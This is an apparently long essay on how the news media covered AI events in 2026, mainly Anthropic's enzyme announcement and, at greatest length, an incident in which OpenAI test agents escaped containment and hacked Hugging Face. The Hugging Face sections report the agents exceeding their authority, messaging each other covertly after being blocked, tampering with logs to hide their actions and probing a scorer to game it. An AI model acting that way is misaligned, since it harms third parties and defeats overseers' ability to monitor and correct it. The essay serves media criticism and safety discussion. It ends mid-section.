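A company announcing a new capability has more reason to exaggerate than one disclosing a fault. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), published on 23 September, claimed that the system was new to science and that Claude had found it "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, so the comparison was bound to attract attention.

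The preprint gave more detail, which Constantin summarised. Anthropic's scientists asked AI agents to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Without further human input, the agents searched a large database, scored 3,564 candidate protein families and filed 19 reports for people to review, in 949 sessions over 21.5 hours. One agent noticed a repeating pattern in the DNA next to an unusual enzyme. Anthropic's scientists then ran laboratory tests, but did not show what the system does, or even that the enzyme is active. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that the function was unknown, and Constantin put this in her headline.

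Reuters' *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026) attributed the claim to the company and said Claude had helped, whereas Anthropic's own headline said Claude had made the discovery. Kanchwala's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* (2026), in India's Free Press Journal, made a stronger claim than Reuters, with a headline that continued "That Could Rewrite The Future Of Gene Editing". According to the article's summary, the system's role and applications were still under investigation. Amodei had already mentioned gene editing. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he had announced a "Claude-led discovery" that could turn out to be a new way to edit genes.

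The New York Times reported the challenge four days after the announcement, and The Irish Times ran the story the next day as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found the pattern. He had used Claude extensively in that work and kept unpublished drafts on a private account. *MIT Technology Review* then reported that Anthropic's claims had angered other biologists, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary on the website Newsroom America. One of them argued in a widely shared post that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that the discovery is working out what the cluster does.

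CNN's 8 October article on the dispute, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026), put Amodei's phrase in quotation marks. According to Recul's account of CNN's reporting, Mestre called the result "essentially the same finding" as his own. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and said he could not show that it had. He thought it more likely that human knowledge and direction had played a larger part in the search than the company implied. Anthropic denied having learned from his conversations with Claude, though it did not answer CNN's request for comment. Because Mestre's work was unpublished, outsiders could not compare it with Anthropic's.

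Other scientists found the result interesting but disputed the company's description of it. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called it "genuinely intriguing". Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said that AI systems were very good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field", and pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors were senior molecular biologists. This was a good objection to the claim of independence, and he could make it because Anthropic had published the author list.

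The challenge did not reach every reader. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) appeared in Smithsonian Magazine two days after the *Times* story. Its summary noted that the system's function was unknown, but called the work a major advance because the AI had made the discovery "mostly on its own", which was the point in dispute.

Coverage of both the enzyme and blackmail stories was more likely to keep the idea that an AI had acted by itself than to mention the human preparation. Although the blackmail story made the AI look dangerous and the enzyme story made it look brilliant, both could persuade a reader that it was powerful and independent. Outsiders could challenge the enzyme story much more easily, since biologists knew the field and one said he had the same result. Critics of the blackmail test could try similar prompts once the model was on sale,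 but only Anthropic knew how many other scenarios its testers had tried.

### Outages with AI in the headline

AI sometimes makes headlines without an announcement from an AI company. In mid-November 2026, faults interrupted services at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency. The aviation fault stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft said that AI and AI agents had not caused its outage.

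AI did have an indirect connection to one of them. AI tools had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations were rushing to install fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems, including the NSA's, had failed to restart after the fixes were installed. Senator Mark Warner thought there was good reason to believe the disruptions were unintended consequences of efforts to make systems safer, and called them a wake-up call about how fast AI was moving.

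The Associated Press headline is therefore defensible, since "raising the stakes" does not mean "causing the outages", but someone who read only the headline could easily take it that way. The Week's headline from the day before, *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026), went further and presupposed that AI had driven the outages. The evidence supported an indirect role for AI in one outage, and nothing comparable for the airlines or the bank.

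The wire story also changed after publication. By 25 November, Grantham-Philips and colleagues had added a cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system to their opening list of disruptions. They kept the headline and, a few lines below the list, the statement that nothing connected the latest outages to cybercriminals. When BNN Bloomberg republished the Associated Press story, it kept that headline on the article but titled the web page "Tech outages: Can they be avoided in interconnected world?", so someone who found the page through a search engine might have seen no mention of AI.

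No AI company supplied this frame. The reporters had a real development to explain and several outages in a week, and a politician and security experts were willing to connect the two. Theories that focus on company press releases would not account for AI becoming the subject of a story in this way.

### Payments to newsrooms

Some news organisations have a financial interest in the companies they cover. The Associated Press agreed in 2023 to license part of its archive to OpenAI, and News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, signed a deal with OpenAI in 2024. Axios received funding from OpenAI in 2025 to expand its local newsrooms. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in 2023, so it also has a stake in how the public sees AI companies.

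A critic could suspect that licensing deals make publishers too gentle with AI companies. Philanthropic money might push coverage the other way, and the same critic could suspect that it makes publishers too interested in disaster. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, for example, funds fellowships that place reporters in newsrooms to cover AI. Its donors have included Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a foundation that also funds research on catastrophic risks from AI.

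The content analyses of AI news provide no evidence that either kind of payment changes coverage. Vicsek and colleagues' sample ended in June 2022, before any of these deals, and Allaham and colleagues compared American outlets by political leaning, not by funding. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, the *Journal* was already much more positive about AI than the *Times* in 2021 and 2022, before the *Journal*'s publisher signed a contract with OpenAI and the *Times* sued the company. If the two papers differ in the same way today, the money is probably not the main reason.

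A better test would track the same outlets before and after a deal and compare them with similar outlets that signed none. Researchers would also need to separate coverage of the paying company from coverage of its competitors. For example, Axios's blackmail story appeared four months after its agreement with OpenAI, but it was about Anthropic. A skeptic could say Axios was happy to embarrass OpenAI's rival, and a single article is not enough evidence to confirm or rule that out.

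Grants for reporters probably affect the amount of coverage more than its tone. A newsroom that gets a reporter at a reduced cost will almost certainly publish more about that reporter's subject, which could make AI seem more important to readers even if every article were balanced. Any difference in tone would be harder to interpret, because people who apply for AI reporting fellowships probably already think the subject matters.

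### What disclosure gives each side

Anthropic itself published the best material for criticising its announcements. Reporters learned from the company that the blackmail scenario left the model two options, and critics of the enzyme claim could read in the announcement that nobody knew what the system did. If Anthropic had published nothing, outsiders might never have heard of the blackmail test and would have been much less able to judge the behaviour of a model already on sale.

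But with disclosure, the company also chooses the experiment, the date and the first description. This was as true of OpenAI's disclosures between July and September 2026 as of Anthropic's. Journalists can remove the company's adjectives and quote critics, but they are still writing about the event the company selected. The blackmail test was vivid, with a villain, a victim and a secret. A dull result in the same system card could matter more for safety but get no coverage.

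Harsh headlines can also discourage disclosure. After the launch, Aengus Lynch, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X that blackmail appeared "across all frontier models", which the BBC quoted in the seventh and eighth paragraphs of its story. If he was right, a competitor could have seen the same behaviour in its own model, said nothing and avoided the headlines. Anthropic partly corrected this imbalance in June by testing other companies' models. The tests also shifted attention from a fault in one company's product to a problem for the whole industry. That suited Anthropic, but the results were useful evidence whatever the motive for publishing them.

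Journalists would depend less on the company's choices if outside evaluators could select some of the tests and publish the results on their own schedule. Failing that, a reporter can ask how many scenarios the testers tried, which ones produced nothing remarkable, and whether anyone outside the company saw the results before launch. A system card can help her correct a misleading headline, but she cannot use it to learn about tests the company left out.

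## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026 in the news

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, although no human had told them to. Unlike the fictional victim in Anthropic's blackmail test, Hugging Face was a real company, and it published its account before OpenAI did. OpenAI therefore didn't choose when the story became public, and reporters could compare its statements with Hugging Face's findings.

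### How the story came out

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company did not know which model was behind it, had reported the attack to law enforcement, and apologised for any disruption. The attacker was still unidentified four days later, when Axios published *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The story treated the breach as an early example of AI-led hacking and mentioned cybercriminals and foreign governments as the attackers to expect next. It did not suggest that an AI company had caused the attack during a test.

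On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named itself as the source of the incident in a post titled "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". It called the incident "unprecedented", disclosed that it had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and promised more details. At a press round table two days later, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the incident, according to Fortune (2026). The next day, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date.

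Hugging Face published a 23-page technical timeline on 27 July, and OpenAI responded the next day by adding seven bullet points to its old post. Forlini (2026) compared the two in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* and listed what OpenAI had still not explained. OpenAI did give new details in the bullets, acknowledging that the agents had also got into four accounts on other companies' services and saying that the unnamed model in its first statement was an internal prototype it had never meant to release.

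On 5 August, OpenAI staff disclosed in a presentation at the Black Hat security conference that the agents had been inside OpenAI's own systems before they reached Hugging Face's, as Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported. OpenAI had discovered in early July that the agents were leaving one another messages without permission and had tried to stop them, but Fortune (2026) reported that the agents soon found another way.

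The fullest accounts came on 26 August, when OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups that OpenAI had asked to study the agents' behaviour, published a 91-page analysis of the week of the attack.

In September, coverage extended beyond Hugging Face. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that hardly anyone had edited in a decade. A day later, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not told the public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company now keeps a page for such cases, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, where it explains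 that it first understood the July attack "primarily as a security issue" and only later as misalignment, meaning that the models pursued their task in ways their developers did not intend. On 26 September, Axios reported that there might have been thousands of incidents.

The FBI declined to comment on the incident in the first week (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). In August, fifteen attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter telling it to preserve everything related to the hack and warning of "an imminent risk of substantial harm" (quoted in Gravestein, 2026, *The great misalignment*). Alabama's attorney general then subpoenaed the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The letter and subpoena gave journalists new reasons to return to the story and could bring out records that OpenAI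 had not chosen to publish.

### Who said "went rogue"

OpenAI's statement of 21 July does not contain the word "rogue", but many reporters attributed it to the company. Reuters' *OpenAI models 'go rogue'* (2026) began "OpenAI said on Tuesday" and continued that an agent "went rogue during a security test". Fatimah (2026) used the same construction in Deutsche Welle's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, which drew on copy from three news agencies. New York Times reporter Conger also used it in *How AI model went rogue and attacked a digital library*. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* attributed the phrase to OpenAI's blog post, which does not contain it.

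Other outlets reported OpenAI's statement differently. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* used the word "rogue" in its headline but made OpenAI's account sound disputable. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) and Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) did not use the word.

Some of the stories also left out the company's decision to reduce the models' safeguards for the test, the fact that most implicated it.

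| Story | "Went rogue" | Reduced safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | First sentence, attributed to OpenAI | Not reported |
| Fatimah, Deutsche Welle | Headline and first sentence, attributed to OpenAI | Not reported |
| Conger, The New York Times | First sentence, attributed to OpenAI | Not reported |
| Scientific American | Headline and first sentence, attributed to OpenAI | Not reported |
| NPR | Headline, as OpenAI's claim | Fourth paragraph |
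| Claims Journal | Not used | Second paragraph |
| Axios | Not used | Midway through |

Four of the seven stories opened with a machine going rogue, and all four left out the company's decision, which OpenAI had disclosed in the first paragraph of its statement. Seven stories are too few to establish a pattern, and the Reuters and Times stories used here are versions republished by other newspapers, which may have cut them.

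By journalistic convention, "OpenAI said" without quotation marks introduces a paraphrase, and "went rogue" could paraphrase OpenAI's account of models doing something it had not intended. But readers cannot tell which words are the company's, and paraphrase gives reporters a lot of freedom. Claims Journal's story, based on the same post, began by reporting that OpenAI "said" its models had "inadvertently" hacked Hugging Face, which suggests an accident rather than a rebellion. Neither "inadvertently" nor "went rogue" appears in the post.

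Critics then blamed OpenAI for the phrase. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher in Bavaria, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the company was in effect saying "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model". Hannes Cools of the University of Amsterdam made a similar complaint to NPR and pointed out that switching off safeguards is a human decision.

Judging by the statement, they were wrong about the source of the word, but they had a point about how OpenAI told the story. Its description of the attack attributes nearly every action to the models, which were "hyperfocused" and went to "extreme lengths", and treats the company's own choices as background. Straight Arrow concluded that national media had mostly kept the press release's framing. More precisely, reporters kept OpenAI's facts and its focus on the models, but described the events with a more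 frightening verb.

The attribution soon disappeared. The Nightly, an Australian newspaper, republished Conger's story under a headline that mentioned neither OpenAI nor its statement. One day after the disclosure, *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) stated the claim as fact in its headline, although an expert in the article said the models had never deviated from their assigned goal. By 2 August, CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026) had stated in its opening, without naming a source, that a model "went rogue".

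Scientific American's first headline about the incident called the agent "rogue", and its first article said the agent "ran amok". The magazine later reconsidered in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, which noted that headlines had used "rogue" and warned that the word suggests rebellion or malice. The article did not mention the magazine's own earlier wording. The experts it interviewed disagreed about whether "rogue" was fair, which is part of a wider dispute about describing machines in human terms.

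### What later evidence changed

Later evidence supported Hugging Face's first account. OpenAI confirmed the AI's role five days later, and METR and Redwood examined that role in about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Without this evidence, a sceptic might have suspected that a company with weak security was blaming a sophisticated AI for a careless employee's mistake.

Later reports contradicted OpenAI's account of how it learned of the attack. In July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, accordingly reported that OpenAI had detected the attack and contacted Hugging Face. A week later, Reuters cited unnamed people who said, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), that OpenAI had noticed the attack only after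 the FBI knew of it. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* relayed that OpenAI had been unaware of the attack until Hugging Face published.

The August reports largely confirmed these sources' accounts. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gave the order of events. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. On the 17th, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. An internal alert followed on the 19th, and on the 20th OpenAI staff found that the intruder was their own AI. OpenAI's July sentence accurately described the alert but gave no date, so a reader could easily have thought the company detected the agents during the attack.

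Accounts of the motive also changed. OpenAI had mistakenly written that the models broke in to get the solutions to a test, and early stories that followed its statement closely described an attempt to cheat by stealing the answers. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents could already produce the answers before they attacked. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make it accept those answers as honestly earned, and they also tampered with the logs of their own actions. OpenAI added in its summary that the effort was pointless, because the company's version of the scorer did not check what the agents assumed it did.

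This correction weakened one of the more reassuring judgments of the first week. Cambridge professor Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had told Nolan on 22 July that the incident showed no sign of scheming or of the models trying to mislead their users. That was reasonable given what OpenAI had released by then. Within a day or two of the event, reporters were asking experts to interpret it, when the main account came from the company under scrutiny. Few readers would have seen the same experts revise their views a month later.

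Some corrections made the story less alarming. After reports that the agents had accessed the systems of Modal Labs, another technology company, Hugging Face amended its account to say that they had entered only through a Modal customer's unsecured application. On 28 July, Axios described Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as being in Washington to promote "his company's latest model, which just hacked into Hugging Face". OpenAI said the same day that no model it planned to release soon had been involved. OpenAI was partly responsible for the confusion because it had originally called the unnamed model "pre-release".

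Most of the new information made the incident look worse. Conger's story had dated it to the previous week, but the agents had begun misusing OpenAI's systems in May, and an internal team had seen some of this by the end of that month. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. Axios also reported in August that the agents had read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI's first statement included none of this, although the company may not have worked it out by then.

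On 29 September, The New York Times reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time. The *Times* had seen the messages, which makes its account stronger than one based on an anonymous recollection. OpenAI responded that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reports.

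The emails showed readers a different kind of failure. In its August summary, OpenAI attributed its slow response partly to information that never reached the right managers. According to the *Times*, senior people had received a warning about monitoring and decided that the schedule mattered more. The warning seems to have been general, so it does not prove that they could have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face. But within hours, the critic Gary Marcus called for the company to replace its management (*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, 2026).

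### The first week and the follow-ups

The August stories were much more exact than the July ones. Reporters replaced "last week" and "went rogue" with dates, numbers of agents and a list of missed signals. By October, NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported in one sentence that OpenAI's agents had hacked companies, communicated without authorisation and tried to hide their actions. The public did not know two of those three facts when NPR first covered the story.

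Coverage remained dramatic even when it was precise. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It also said the agents had "built an organization" with a "new boss" and had "sacrificed their own". This time some of the drama came from OpenAI, whose summary quoted agents calling themselves a "swarm", described an "ecosystem" of agents, and reported that some had "walked away" from the group on ethical grounds.

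Journalists' paraphrases also continued to be stronger than OpenAI's own words. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, went further than the technical report, in which OpenAI wrote only that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The headline was still a fair inference, because OpenAI also wrote in its summary that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

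Prominence is harder to compare. General news organisations on several continents ran the July story within two days, and many put its most frightening element in the headline. Much of the detailed reporting in August came from outlets such as Axios, Fortune and The Next Web, whose readers already follow business or technology. If that difference held across the press, more people would have seen the simple version than the corrected one. Testing this would require counting the articles and recording where editors placed them. The *Times* investigation in September shows that a general newspaper could make the story prominent again when it had its own discovery to report.

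By 16 July, five days before OpenAI came forward, the attack was over and Hugging Face had announced that an AI had carried it out alone. Reuters reported that this had rattled cybersecurity specialists, but the breach became a story about AI escaping its makers only after OpenAI disclosed its role. OpenAI's involvement mattered because a laboratory losing control of its own models is a different problem from a criminal using one. It also helped interest people who knew ChatGPT but had never heard of Hugging Face.

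### Four readings of the incident

Some security experts thought OpenAI had used the incident to advertise itself. Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow that the company's statement was "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Heather Ceylan, chief information security officer at the software company Box, thought both companies came out looking suspiciously good, with OpenAI showing off a frightening capability while presenting itself as responsible. The statement partly supports these criticisms. OpenAI mentioned the partnership in the title, ended with a grateful quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive, and invited security teams to apply for access to its models.

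The order of disclosure makes a planned stunt very unlikely. OpenAI would have had to know about the attack before the victim announced it, and the evidence suggests it did not. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement and, according to its co-founder Clem Delangue, suspected an AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated. The incident also hurt OpenAI, which paused some of its training, delayed its Astra model and faced legal demands from several states. The narrower charge, that OpenAI promoted its products while disclosing something it would have struggled to hide, is much more convincing. It is also closer to what Hutchins and Ceylan argued. Neither suggested the hack was fake, and Hutchins thought the real story was OpenAI's recklessness.

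Scientific American's first headline used the verb "admits", presenting OpenAI's statement as a confession. OpenAI deserves some credit for identifying itself publicly a day after making the connection, when Hugging Face had not named it. Philip Torr, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told the magazine that some companies might have been less forthcoming. But in July OpenAI admitted involvement much more clearly than fault. It wrote only in its August summary that the incident "should never have occurred" and that early signals "should have" led to a faster response.

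Outsiders also repeatedly disclosed facts before OpenAI did, and the company seems to have admitted more as other people found things out. Hugging Face published the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible, Reuters reported OpenAI's ignorance a month before the company set out the dates, and the Nightingale Collective revealed the wiki episode a day before OpenAI acknowledged it. Forlini noticed that even the August report did not include the instructions OpenAI's researchers had given the agents. Without them, it is difficult to judge how far the agents exceeded their orders.

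A third group thought the test was badly built. Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, told Conger that OpenAI had apparently not created an adequate test environment. Stephen Casper of Harvard thought it was neither well isolated nor well monitored. The August evidence strengthened their case considerably, because OpenAI revealed that it had not run its usual monitors on these tests. OpenAI also reported that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. However, the company has an interest in showing that its public products are safer than its experiments.

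Poor containment let the agents out, and a stronger barrier would have protected Hugging Face, but this does not explain why hundreds of agents joined an attack on a company that had nothing to do with their assignment. In OpenAI's extracts from their reasoning, some agents noted that the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on, while others refused to take part. OpenAI also found that it had rewarded similar cheating during training.

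Some of the coverage supports treating the incident as a real warning. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University told NPR that it showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model used for hacking. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the popular blog Astral Codex Ten, called it a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success in ways its makers did not intend. Axios used the phrase "warning shot" in a headline on 28 July, and OpenAI used it to describe the incident a month later. By then Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests, so the problem was not limited to one company.

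OpenAI also benefits from this reading. Calling the incident a warning "for us and for the world" presents it as everyone's problem, and having built something dangerously capable is more flattering than having ignored an alert in June. But part of the evidence for the warning comes from outside OpenAI, in the victim's records, the findings of outside researchers who read the transcripts, and competitors' reports of similar failures. The same evidence supports the criticism of OpenAI's containment, so reporters could cover both the warning and the criticism.

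## The dispute over "rogue" and other human words for machines

On 23 September 2026, two months after reporters first wrote that OpenAI's agents had gone rogue, the Associated Press Stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow, reminded journalists on X to avoid language that gives AI systems human characteristics. The post began, "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand." Landymore (2026), in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*, collected angry replies from people at three of the largest AI companies. They were arguing partly about what AI systems are and partly about what a news story needs to tell its readers.

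### What the AP asks for

The AP gave journalists the same advice before the post appeared. In August 2023, Meir announced in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* that journalists should not attribute human characteristics to AI systems or use gendered pronouns for them. The AP also asked journalists to remember that the people who build these systems have their own biases and aims. Garance Burke, the reporter who led the work, told the Reuters Institute that journalists had a particular duty to explain the technology accurately because many countries regulated it lightly.

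The AP wants reporters to replace human language with an explanation of what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect, according to Anika Collier Navaroli's discussion of the post in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*. In its 2023 guidance, the AP also mentioned who makes money from a system, and warned against quoting company representatives on the power of their products without checking their claims. In May 2026, the AP added an entry for "AI agent", which Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, summarised as a system designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution. Reporters can use the last part of that definition as a reminder to ask whom the agent was working for.

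The four verbs in the AP's post all concern minds, but Nguyen and Wischnewski found that most human wording in AI news concerns action. "Went rogue" describes an action and hints at a motive. In the same post, the AP also warned against ascribing human "behaviors" to machines, which presumably covers "rogue". Read literally, the warning would also cover "searched" and "attacked", which reporters would struggle to avoid when writing about AI agents.

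### Overstating what the machine can do

Critics of human wording often argue that it exaggerates a system's abilities. The linguist Emily Bender and the computing researcher Nanna Inie made this case in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026). They took the idea from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that colleagues who called the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" were assuming what they were supposed to demonstrate. He suggested calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether they could convince anyone that it understood something.

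The same objection applies to a headline that says a model "understood" a threat when the article has evidence only of what the model did. Bender and Inie also cite research in which people associated greater competence with the term "artificial intelligence" than with "decision support systems" or "sophisticated statistical models".

A later guide, *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026), proposes replacements for wording that makes AI sound human. "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT", and a system's "goal" becomes its "success condition". For "AI agent", the guide suggests "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", partly for its unpleasant acronym, and invites better ideas. It concedes that some of its alternatives are clunky.

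Bender and Inie worry mostly that people will trust these systems too much, while Weatherby (2026), in *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They're Human*, worries that people will fear them too much. In this New York Times essay, he accepts that some human language is harmless, such as saying that a dog loves its owner, but objects to a kind that starts in AI research and spreads to headlines and policy. For example, researchers at Anthropic compared models that learn to cheat to Edmund in *King Lear*, who hears himself called base and decides to live up to it. In their view, a model that learns to cheat in one area comes to see itself as a wrongdoer and misbehaves more widely.

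Weatherby is right that comparing a model to Shakespeare's Edmund implies it has a grievance and a personality, and the models may have neither. But if training a model to cheat at one task makes it misbehave at others, that is a problem for anyone using the model, whether or not the comparison fits.

"Rogue" could also misdescribe the kind of failure, even when it doesn't exaggerate how serious the failure was. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) argue that language models extend whatever "plot" they have been given and cannot question whether it has become absurd. On this account, the attack on Hugging Face showed the limits of the agents' intelligence. Archer and Suhendra still think the systems pose real risks. A system that cannot question a harmful plan may be as dangerous to its victim as one that chose the plan.

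### Moving the blame

The other main objection is that describing machines in human terms shifts responsibility from the company to the machine. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that people might hold a system responsible if it seemed to have intentions, and pay less attention to its developers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car crash, after which people may discuss the car's poor judgment when they should be discussing its developers, the company or its operators. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) extends the argument to policy documents and recommends more "operational" language.

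This objection does not depend on the one about exaggeration. "The software deleted the files" leaves out the people involved without implying that the software has a mind. "OpenAI taught its agents to want a high score at any cost" attributes a desire to the agents but still blames the company.

*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) applied the argument to the Hugging Face incident by listing what people at OpenAI decided over 64 days. On 5 July, an alert showed that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal tool. OpenAI made partial fixes and resumed the tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began three days later. OpenAI did not shut down the research models until 23 July, three days after tracing the attack to them, and on 29 July it found one last version still running.

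The dates are good evidence that the attack followed from human decisions, but weaker evidence about the effect of words like "rogue". Nguyen and colleagues fear that investigators who start with the agents' behaviour will end up supporting the company's claim that nobody could have foreseen the attack. Yet by their own count, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and four individual attorneys general were investigating the incident by early November. Three months of "rogue" headlines had evidently not convinced these officials that OpenAI was blameless. The wording may matter more to readers, who have no power to compel testimony or documents.

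Readers can also blame a machine more without blaming its maker less. Someone who hears that a dog viciously attacked a child may think worse of the owner who let it off the lead. Similarly, a reader who thinks OpenAI's agents ran wild could blame OpenAI more for failing to control them.

Reporters introduced the word "rogue" themselves in July, although OpenAI later used plenty of human language too. Critics have given a different account of the word's origin. Navaroli wrote that journalists borrow the companies' own human language, and Nguyen and colleagues attributed the "rogue" description to AI companies.

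### The case for "tries" and "deceives"

Researchers were already arguing about this before the AP's post. On 29 August, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an account of the incident that called groups of agents "civilizations" and described agents as feeling, wanting and sacrificing themselves. Hurley (2026) described the reaction in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*. Anil Seth, who studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, called the account "dangerously misleading". Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, replied to another critic that there were "parallel dangers of *insufficient* anthropomorphism". He argued that people who think of these systems only as tools will imagine them as more passive and less intelligent than they are. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon wrote that picturing "guys living in computers" would probably prepare people better for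 the future than avoiding the comparison.

Shevlin also replied to the AP that one of its film reviews could say the robot Optimus Prime mourns and loves, and that people routinely use mental language "without literal commitment". This is true of ordinary speech, as when someone says a thermostat thinks the room is cold. But readers of a film review know the robot is fictional, while a newspaper reader may not know how literally to take "the AI wanted to survive".

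Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should be making "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". His objection is to the AP's statement about what AI systems are, which the AP could withdraw without changing its advice. Dean Ball of OpenAI went further, saying that AI systems clearly do think and understand. He thought a definition of thinking was wrong if it excluded systems that can solve Millennium Problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics.

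A reporter can use a word like "tries" without agreeing with Ball. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended such words decades ago with what he called the intentional stance. The easiest way to predict a chess computer's next move is to assume that it wants to win, whatever is happening inside it. More recently, OpenAI's agents kept leaving one another messages after the company tried to stop them. Someone told only that the agents had written text to a certain location would expect blocking that location to solve the problem, while someone told that the agents were trying to communicate would expect them to look for another route.

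Mechanical wording can also make a hazard sound smaller. The agents tampered with the logs of their own actions. A reporter could write that they "produced inaccurate log entries", but that would also describe a harmless bug, and it omits the fact a security team most needs to know, that the changes hid what the agents had done. "Deceived" conveys this in one word. Mechanical wording doesn't always make the company's role clear, either. OpenAI's first statement referred to "anomalous activity", which avoids giving the agents human qualities but also doesn't mention any people.

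All three people in Landymore's article who objected to the AP's post worked for companies that benefit when their products seem to think. That is a reason to examine their arguments carefully, but employment does not reliably predict opinion in this dispute. Hurley found that Atoosa Kasirzadeh, also at Google DeepMind, wanted researchers to stop using terms such as "suicide" for an agent's shutdown, and that Sam Altman still insisted that AI was a tool.

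The argument from prediction supports some human words much better than others. "Tried to" gives readers an idea of what an agent might do next. "Became giddy with excitement", a phrase Seth objected to, adds nothing that anyone could check. "Rogue" is harder to judge. It can suggest rebellion, which fits badly with agents that were still trying to score well on their assigned test. But a rogue trader usually breaks a bank's rules while chasing profits for the bank, which is fairly close to what the agents did. An editor who keeps the word could briefly explain which sense applies.

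### One incident in three sentences

A reporter could summarise the attack in at least three ways.

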